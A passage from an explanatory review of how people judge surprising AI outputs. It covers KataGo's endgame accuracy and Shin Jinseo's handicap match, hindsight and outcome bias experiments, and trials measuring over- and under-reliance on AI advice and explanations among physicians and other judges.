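| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same problems with the battles clearly separated | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play of nine of the problems | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Positions from reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then had KataGo play against the solver with a 500-visit search. KataGo preserved the win in 90.8% of games from the third group of positions and in every game from the fourth.

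A program that nearly always finds a correct move can still lose a noticeable share of games it was winning, because one mistake is enough to lose when the margin is half a point. If it found a correct move 98.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would play six correct moves in a row only about 90% of the time.

More search did not reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. With the stronger network, the success rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when the search went deeper. Its estimates for the losing moves had stayed high throughout, so they did not distinguish winning moves from losing ones. In another problem, KataGo failed to find the only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits. Husna and Müller cite similar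 findings in chess, where a small search sometimes replaced a network's correct move with a wrong one.

KataGo was also better at finding a winning move than the strongest one. The solver can sometimes identify a single move as the biggest improvement to the position, even when several others also win. In such cases in the fourth group, KataGo with 100 visits always found a winning move but chose the strongest 73.8% of the time.

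These positions are highly selected. The solver can only handle endgames that split into separate battles. The original problems usually have one or two correct moves, and a half-point error is enough to lose. The easier groups make KataGo look better, because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves and get simpler as the game goes on. None of the percentages measures how often KataGo is wrong in an ordinary game, least of all in the middlegame.

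The study shows the kind of verdict that KataGo cannot settle by itself. Its analysis is decent evidence that move 37 was about as good as the alternatives, but would be poor evidence that the move was half a point better or worse than another. The case against move 78 is stronger because the engine keeps a comfortable lead and players can follow the better reply on a board themselves.

An earlier example comes from Awari, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits and capture them. The best programs, Marvin and Softwari, seemed almost perfect until John Romein and Henri Bal built a database of perfect play in 2002. According to Husna and Müller, the database showed that Marvin had chosen a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%. These percentages don't measure how serious the mistakes were. The programs may still have been far better than any human player, but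 beating everyone else had not shown how close they were to perfect play.

Superhuman Go programs have also had blind spots that an opponent could exploit. Researchers trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, and these beat it in nearly every game. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz, who writes the blog Donkeyspace, that further training has fixed the best-known weakness. Morse expects that many others exist and that most would be harder for people to understand. Such weaknesses matter particularly for surprising moves, which may lead to positions unlike those most common in an engine's training.

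### What Shin Jinseo's win adds

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. He began each game with two stones already on the board, an advantage Morse puts at about 18 points. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out this important condition.

KataGo also played with reduced settings. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, states that Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. According to Morse, the organisers did not turn on a mode designed for handicap games. In that mode, KataGo plays more aggressively, using a network trained against opponents with less search.

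Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), an online course about the match, says the conditions were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. If they did, Shin would win at least two of three games about half the time, so the result would not be surprising. Morse compares the match with fast online games in which FineArt, another strong program, gives professionals two stones and wins about 90% of the time. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win a best-of-three match less than 3% of the time. But those professionals get only a minute per move, so their record is weak evidence of what Shin could do in five hours.

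In an interview with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, Shin did not claim to have beaten AI and said that games without a handicap are still too hard.

Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo in all three games of the match at calculating sharp positions, where long sequences of forced moves decide the result and one mistake can lose the game. Morse also thinks KataGo was much better at judging which of the resulting positions to prefer. KataGo's developer similarly thinks engines in general are weakest in deep tactics, where top professionals can occasionally outcalculate them, though even there engines are still better than people on average.

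The games are mixed evidence for this. Shin started a fight in the first and lost. In the second, he survived an attack by KataGo, which Morse says no one had done before, and won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points with a strategy that 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) describes as taking territory and avoiding fights. So only one of the wins involved surviving a serious fight, and Morse says Shin was ahead throughout that game.

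Viewers who ran KataGo at home during the second game, with much more search, got different moves from the ones it played in the fight. An engine's verdict on a sharp position can therefore depend on how long it runs, and given Husna and Müller's results, we shouldn't assume that the longest run is the most accurate. Where possible, someone should also play out the critical sequence and look for the best defence, as Solomon did with move 78. Move 37, by contrast, had few immediate tactics and needed broad judgement, which is what engines do best.

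The handicap mode was off in the first game, but KataGo placed its second stone in such an unusual spot that Morse thought the mode must be on. Shin thought so too, or at least expected moves designed to exploit a weaker opponent, and played too defensively. Shin later felt forced to overcompensate and started the losing fight. Morse still can't explain the move and considers it extremely unlikely with the mode off. The handicap explanation was reasonable but wrong, and Shin may have lost the game by acting on it.

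### Testing whether people have understood

Experts can also mistake a good move for an error. Morse once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself and decided that one side had overlooked a clever tactic about 50 moves ahead. But the person who ran the game had kept the engine's data, which showed that the search had found the tactic. According to Morse, KataGo played into it anyway because this was the most complicated way to try to avoid a one-point loss. Morse's first explanation would have been believable without those data.

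A better test of an explanation is whether it helps someone find good moves in positions they haven't seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, using the chess version of AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play its search selected from those it rejected. Each pattern might represent a concept, meaning an idea about chess that the network used.

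They then filtered the candidates in two ways. A concept had to be teachable, so they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested whether that version chose better moves in other examples. It also had to be new to people, so they kept concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

In the final experiment, four leading grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

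The study tested only four grandmasters on a small number of positions, too few to estimate precisely how much the lessons helped. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from the last set of positions being easier. The grandmasters also knew that the answers came from AlphaZero, and may have become better at guessing what sort of move it plays without understanding why.

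Even so, this is better evidence of understanding than a plausible commentary, because a commentator who already knows the move can nearly always find something good to say about it. The grandmasters had to answer before they saw the solution, and if they had learned nothing useful from the lessons, their scores could easily have stayed the same or fallen.

The experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have received credit for it. Chess endgames with few pieces would allow a stricter test, because databases give the exact result of every move. Researchers could teach a concept taken from AlphaZero and score the students' moves against the database.

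## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had to choose their moves before they saw the answers. Most people who judge a surprising output do so after they know who won the game or whether the drug worked. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects people's views of how predictable it was (hindsight bias) and how good the decision was (outcome bias).

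### How knowing the outcome changes an estimate

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three of the classic experiments from 1975, all with students in Israel.

In the first experiment, participants read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence that gave a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the groups were given a false outcome.

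In the second experiment, students who had read an outcome had to answer as they would have without knowing it. The table shows the average estimates for the Gurkha war.

| Outcome | First experiment: outcome unknown | First experiment: this outcome reported | Second experiment: outcome unknown | Second experiment: this outcome reported, with instructions to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 29.4% | 29.8% |
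| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 12.4% | 21.2% |

Fischhoff ran the first experiment with four events, two of them twice, which gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people who had not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

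Participants also rated how relevant each fact in the account was, on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" got an average rating of 5.8 from people who believed that the British had won, and 4.1 from people who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Both groups had read the same account but judged different facts to be important, which is one way a rationalisation can start without anyone inventing facts.

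Some of the increase in the first experiment could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four earlier wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. On hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge has good reason to raise the estimate above 50%. (Three wins in five would suggest 60%.)

This defence doesn't work for the second experiment, because those students had to say what they would have thought without the information. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average across the four events, although the Gurkha war showed little effect. In the third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

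People can also misremember predictions they actually made. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An expert who remembers liking a strange move that later proved good may be making the same mistake.

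Fischhoff also expressed the results of the first experiment as likelihood ratios. On average, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely. This would suggest that verdicts on surprising outputs are especially prone to the effect, but part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Each ratio depends on the estimates of a group of about 20 people who didn't know the outcome. If that group happens to give a low estimate, the outcome will look less likely and the increase larger.

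### Judging surprising scientific results

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, asked people to judge the results of scientific research, which are more like AI outputs than history passages are. In one of the studies they used, researchers injected a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, to see whether the virgin rat would behave like a mother towards the pups.

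*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment in which all participants read how some research worked. The hindsight group then learned the result, while the foresight group considered the same result as a possibility. The hindsight group found the result less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the research.

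The question about repeating the research controls for legitimate learning. A result is evidence that the same thing will happen again, so people who know it should be more confident of a repeat than people who don't. But the foresight group also had to suppose that the result had occurred before estimating whether it would recur. Both groups were therefore reasoning from the same evidence, one as fact and the other as supposition, and there is no obvious reason why their answers should differ.

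Asking people whether a result will happen again is also close to asking for a verdict on an AI output, because they have to judge whether the finding is real rather than whether they saw it coming. If merely knowing a result makes people more confident that it will hold up, they may accept a fluke too easily.

People who know the outcome may also undervalue a real discovery. Slovic and Fischhoff were concerned about members of the public who decide that research was unnecessary because its results seem obvious. A judge could likewise see an AI system's finding as obvious in hindsight and give the system no credit, even though nobody had predicted the finding.

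However, the experiments measured confidence, not accuracy. If the results were real, the hindsight group's higher estimates may have been closer to the truth. To find out how often hindsight makes people accept false results, researchers would need to present both real and false ones and count the errors.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and found the bias again. People who knew the result were, on average, 0.40 standard deviations more confident in it than people who didn't (d = 0.40). If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the result will be more confident in it than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That difference could change a close verdict, but many people who knew the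 result would still be less confident than many who didn't.

### A replication that failed

Chen and colleagues also repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, with 890 people, and found a larger average effect of 0.60. But Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was 0.12. They concluded that Fischhoff's experiment has low replicability.

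The smaller sample probably doesn't explain the difference. If the 431 people were divided equally among five groups, as in the original design, each group would have about 86. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time. The effect in Brazil therefore seems to have been much smaller, though the pooled estimate was still in the expected direction.

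The material may matter more. In Fischhoff's own second experiment, the reported outcome of the Gurkha war got a lower estimate in two of the four groups and only a slightly higher one in a third. The only explanation Fischhoff could suggest was sampling error. The other three events showed the bias much more clearly. A passage that produces a weak effect in one language may produce an even weaker one after researchers adapt it for another country.

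Participants may also have differed in how carefully they read, whether they believed the reported outcome, and how they understood the instruction to ignore it. No experiment has separated these explanations. The results suggest that hindsight bias is real but varies a lot with the people and the task, so neither 0.60 nor 0.12 is a safe estimate for experts judging AI outputs.

An online atlas of replications lists two failures and one success for Fischhoff's paper, under the title *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. These results should not count as two-to-one evidence against the paper, because both failures combined the experiment with questions about depressive symptoms and may come from the same project.

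### Rating the decision itself

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment on outcome bias, published in 1988, 20 students rated decisions in 15 medical cases, some of which differed only in who decided and whether the treatment succeeded. The students rated decisions higher when the treatment succeeded. But 20 people are too few for a precise estimate, and because each person saw both outcomes, some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

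*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 692 people. In the scenario, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decides to go ahead, and the operation succeeds or fails. Each participant saw only one ending and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

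| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, although the average rating stayed positive even after a failure. The original effects for these cases were 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, but Baron and Hershey had the same people rate both outcomes, so the sizes are not directly comparable. Neither experiment had a group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

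Participants who said that the outcome should not affect the rating still showed outcome bias. These 44 people gave an average rating of 1.71 if they had read about a success and 0.96 if they had read about a failure. The effect size was 0.64, though with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

Most participants thought the outcome should count in judging a decision. They may have been justifying the ratings they had just given, but their view may also have been reasonable, because an outcome is legitimate evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew.

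Suppose half of all physicians screen their patients carefully and operate only on those with a 4% risk of dying, while the other half are careless and operate on patients with a 12% risk. The overall death rate is then 8%, as in the experiment. If a patient dies, the probability that the physician was careless rises from 50% to 75%. If the patient survives, it falls only to 48%. Someone who knows nothing else about the physician should therefore think worse of the decision after a death.

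This could explain part of the difference in the physician's ratings, since a physician might have had information about the man that the story left out. It would also fit the smaller effect for the patient, who would be less likely to have such information. But people may object more when a physician risks someone else's life. Of the 48 participants whose written reasons raised ethical concerns, 45 were judging the physician. The effect of 0.77 for the patient is still large, given that the story states the risks and benefits.

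How much weight judges should give the outcome of an AI output depends on what else they can examine. If someone has saved an engine's search data, as in the game that Morse studied, the judges can look at its calculations directly, so the outcome adds less evidence.

Hindsight bias may also be connected to useful learning. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) followed up a 2023 study in which people estimated countries' populations. In that study, learning the populations of some countries led people to misremember their earlier estimates for others, but it also improved their estimates for countries they had not yet judged.

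### Does strong surprise remove the bias?

Mazursky and Ofir argued in 1990 that a very surprising outcome can reverse hindsight bias. People then feel that they could never have expected the outcome, rather than that they knew it all along, and they rate it as less foreseeable than people who don't know what happened do. In 1994, Mark and Mellor disputed that the experiments had shown a reversal. Ofir and Mazursky argued again in 1997 that strong surprise can reverse the bias.

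This is hard to test. Someone who says "I could never have expected that" may be describing a feeling rather than estimating a probability. If people who don't know the outcome give it only a 2% chance, people who do know it can hardly give a lower estimate. Sorting participants by how surprised they say they are after learning the outcome would also be misleading. Hindsight bias reduces reported surprise, so the people who still report a lot of it will tend to be those with little bias.

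Pezzo's sense-making model, published in 2003, may explain why surprise sometimes increases hindsight bias and sometimes reduces it. An expected outcome needs no explanation, so it produces little hindsight bias. A surprising outcome makes people search for reasons. If they find a satisfying one, the surprise fades and the outcome seems foreseeable, which increases the bias. If they don't, they remain surprised, and the bias may disappear or reverse.

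Pezzo's model was not about AI, but it suggests that experts who see a puzzling AI output should at first say that they could not have predicted it. Once somebody gives them an explanation they find convincing, they should begin to see the output as more predictable and remember having fewer doubts. A false explanation should have the same effect as a true one, provided it satisfies them. These predictions are inferences from the model, not experimental results.

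People may be more likely to accept an output as correct if it seems foreseeable. In the first of two experiments by Munnich and colleagues, people who found a scientific result more surprising also thought it less likely to recur, with correlations from −0.24 to −0.47 across the four results. An explanation that reduces surprise might therefore increase acceptance, though a correlation cannot establish this.

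Munnich and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that support parts of the model. Wong (1995) had people read about 12 studies of teaching methods, with either the real result or its opposite. Adding an explanation made the stated result seem more obvious. Maguire and colleagues (2011) used stories about events such as someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. People who read a plausible explanation, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm, were less surprised than people who had to think of their own.

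Munnich and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their new experiments. They showed participants material from four published studies, on topics such as television and children's language, testing 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students. Some participants read only the design, some also read the result, and some read the result with an explanation. Knowing the result or the explanation made little consistent difference to how surprised participants were or whether they thought the result would recur. Among the students, those who had read an explanation were on average slightly more surprised than those who had read only the design.

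This is weaker evidence against Pezzo's model than it seems, because the procedure may have removed the bias. Before giving their ratings, everyone had to explain how the opposite result could have occurred, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this was enough to correct for the bias. The people who did not know the result also had to think of a reason why it might occur, so all three groups had an explanation for it in mind, whether they had read it or made it up.

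### What helps

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of work since Fischhoff's experiments, concludes that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it. *Prejudices about Bias* (Fischhoff, 1985) describes a review of studies that tried to fix supposed flaws in the experimental tasks, for example by giving participants more reason to care about the answer. None of these changes consistently improved participants' judgements.

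Asking people to consider the opposite result works better. Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias shrank but did not disappear when people had to explain how the research could have turned out differently. For an AI output, this would mean asking judges to explain why it might be wrong before they decide whether it is right.

Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and colleagues (2002) that again used the Gurkha war. People asked for two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely, but people asked for ten saw it as less likely, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the alternative was implausible.

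Drawing attention to the reasoning behind a decision may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who found less outcome bias when people considered the decision-maker's intentions before giving a rating.

Withholding the outcome is more reliable, since people can't be influenced by something they don't know. It would have prevented the whole average shift of 10.8 points in Fischhoff's first experiment. According to *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, the historian Douglas Freeman avoided learning about later events while working on each period of his biography of the American Civil War general Robert E. Lee. He would still have known who won the war, though. Radiologists also can't forget the outcome when they re-read scans of patients they know to have cancer.

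Judges who never learn the outcome lose legitimate evidence. A reasonable compromise is for judges to record a rating of the output before they learn the outcome, then revise it afterward. The difference between the two ratings shows how much the outcome influenced the judges, and they can be asked to justify the change.

Judges who record their predictions beforehand can check them instead of relying on memory, but recording them may not change how predictable the result feels. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their research by publicly recording their plans before seeing the results. Preregistration had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how expected the researchers said their results seemed afterwards. With this sample size, the true correlation is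 probably between about −0.11 and 0.09.

The researchers in the study had chosen for themselves whether to preregister, so it was not an experiment. The study also did not test the main advantage of a written prediction, which is that other people can check it. If an expert wrote that an AI system's proposal had a 5% chance of working but later remembers the figure as 30%, other people can still find the 5% in the record.

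Regular feedback on recorded predictions can also make people's confidence more accurate. Fischhoff gives the example of American weather forecasters. When they are 70% confident of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make many similar forecasts, soon find out whether they were right, and work for an institution that rewards them for being honest about uncertainty. Someone judging whether an AI system has found a useful drug may wait years for a single result.

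## Experiments on people judging AI advice and its explanations

Doctors and engineers often have to accept or reject an AI system's advice long before they learn the outcome. To test how well people judge such advice, researchers use cases whose answers they already know and show participants advice that is right in some cases and wrong in others.

### How the experiments work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a simple experiment with 2,784 people. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how. Each participant saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those had a wrong figure.

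People judging AI advice can over-rely on it, by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it, by rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but someone who knows nothing about a subject may also accept wrong advice because they have no evidence against it.

The participants caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to detect.

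About half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work made them reject fewer figures, so over-reliance went up and under-reliance went down. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, so looking only at accuracy would have shown almost no change.

People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than enthusiasts. They caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. But the design favoured sceptics, because four of the seven figures were wrong. A person who rejected everything would score 57%, and a person who accepted everything would score 43%. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, rejecting everything would score 10% and accepting everything would score 90%.

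### Telling right from wrong, and how much evidence to demand

Signal detection theory separates two things that an accuracy score mixes together. One is sensitivity, which is how well a judge can tell right outputs from wrong ones. The other is the criterion, which is how much evidence the judge demands before accepting. The usual formulas are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, and F is the false acceptance rate. Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and a lower c means the judge accepts outputs on weaker evidence.

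Consider two invented judges.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Accuracy when half of the outputs are right | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy when 10% of the outputs are right | 78% | 62% |

In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, nobody could distinguish these judges by their accuracy, although the lenient one accepts twice as many wrong outputs. The difference shows up when they move to a job where right outputs are rare. (If 90% of outputs were right, the lenient judge would be the better one.)

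Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this kind of shift in 290 British adults. Participants saw sets of 16 words and had to judge whether a given theme connected some of them. Some themes were genuine and others only looked plausible. The AI advice came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller randomly assigned people to one of five conditions:

- no AI help;
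- a yes-or-no recommendation;
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain it was;
- a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations;
- tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation.

All three groups that saw a recommendation said yes on weaker evidence than the group without AI. Their criterion for saying yes fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, 0.21 with the exploration tools added, and 0.34 with the explanation added. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the conditions.

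If a judge accepts 20% of wrong outputs and 60% of right ones, a fall of 0.34 with no change in sensitivity would raise those rates to 31% and 72%.

This change did not necessarily make judgments worse, because people without recommendations were very cautious, and cautious judges miss many genuine themes. The AI may also simply have recommended "yes" more often than cautious people choose it, which would lower the measured criterion of anyone who followed its recommendations. Each person judged only ten puzzles in each of the two phases, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone undetected.

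Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had better sensitivity, but knowledge did not predict their criterion. These "experts" were members of the public with more relevant knowledge, not professionals. The lack of a link between knowledge and the criterion also does not quite show that recommendations moved both groups equally.

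### Physicians who receive wrong advice

The best-known early experiment on this in medicine was by Dratsch and colleagues. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

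Newer trials use language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

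Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if those cases account for the whole difference, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each.

However, the trial had no group without AI. Suppose a physician would score 60% on a case alone and 85% with good advice, but would ignore bad advice and still score 60%. The comparison would show a 25-point loss even though the bad advice did not mislead the physician. The trial is good evidence that physicians score lower when the advice contains errors than when it does not, but it cannot show how much of that difference comes from automation bias.

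*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial comparing physicians' diagnoses with and without AI suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but its suggestions appeared on the screen in only about half of them, chosen at random. Physicians included a correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% of the time when they could not.

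When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. But physicians who could not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time anyway, because difficult cases mislead people and machines alike. Only the difference of 17 points could be due to the advice, and the trial was too small to be confident that there was any effect. (Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.)

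A surprising output contradicts what the judge already thinks, so the most relevant cases are those where the physician and the AI disagree at first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded such cases directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered questions alone, saw an answer with cited sources from a system called CORA, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

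In 219 of the 736 decisions, exactly one of the two was right at first.

| | CORA was right, physician wrong | Physician was right, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 171 | 48 |
| Physician ended with the right answer | 110 (64.3%) | 31 (64.6%) |
| Physician ended with a wrong answer | 61 | 17 |

The physicians' rejections of CORA's advice were much less reliable than their acceptances, because CORA was right in 78% of these disagreements, although the two percentages make the physicians look equally good at accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice. Physicians failed to adopt a right answer from CORA 61 times and kept a right answer of their own 31 times, so only about a third of their refusals were justified. They ended up right in 64% of these cases, and would have been right in 78% if they had always deferred to CORA.

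According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA generalises from results like these, arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two working together. Always deferring to the AI would have been the better policy on CORA's questions, but those questions came from existing medical benchmarks with known answers. A physician who always defers also no longer catches errors in cases where the system is unusually bad.

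Under-reliance seems to occur in clinics too. In a 2026 trial of a language model in primary care, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the system gave when it flagged something in a patient's record as wrong or harmful. They rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These ratings are expert opinion and don't show what happened to the patients, and partly following the advice could mean many things. Still, a trial designed to measure only over-reliance would have missed this under-reliance.

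### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation could reveal a flaw in the AI's advice, which would increase sensitivity, or it could just make the advice more convincing, which would lower the criterion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that findings on explanations conflict. It cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations seemed to help people use AI support more efficiently, and work by Bansal and colleagues in which some kinds of explanation increased over-reliance.

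Three studies from 2026 report separate figures for right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) added verbal explanations to AI advice that drew on more than one kind of input. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to different formats of GPT-4 advice on 20 patient cases. The table compares advice with and without an explanation. For the radiologists, the explanation was step-by-step reasoning, and the table gives ranges because the results varied with whether the accompanying text was accurate.

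| Study | Right advice accepted: without → with explanation | Wrong advice overridden: without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 81–90% → 91–94% | 69–75% → 70% |

Explanations increased acceptance of correct advice in all three studies, but they clearly helped people overcome wrong advice only on the LSAT questions. The AI was right on 60% of those questions, so the percentages imply that people's accuracy rose from about 49% with advice alone to about 73% with explanations. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

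The type of question may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A radiologist can check a claim about what a shadow on a scan usually means only against memory. However, the studies differ in many other respects, and none of them randomly varied how easy the explanations were to check. Explanations written by experts also helped less on the LSAT questions than those from a language model (68.3% acceptance of right advice and 36.2% recovery from wrong advice), so how much an explanation helps depends on more than whether readers can check it against the text.

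In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong AI advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it was a bare diagnosis. The researchers draw a more favourable conclusion, because radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They attribute this to a better ability to spot the model's errors. The step-by-step format does look much safer than a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, since radiologists given the list followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

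The comparison is also uneven because GPT-4's accuracy varied by format. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65%. The figure for wrong advice with reasoning therefore comes from only four patient cases, and some of the wrong cases differed between formats. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

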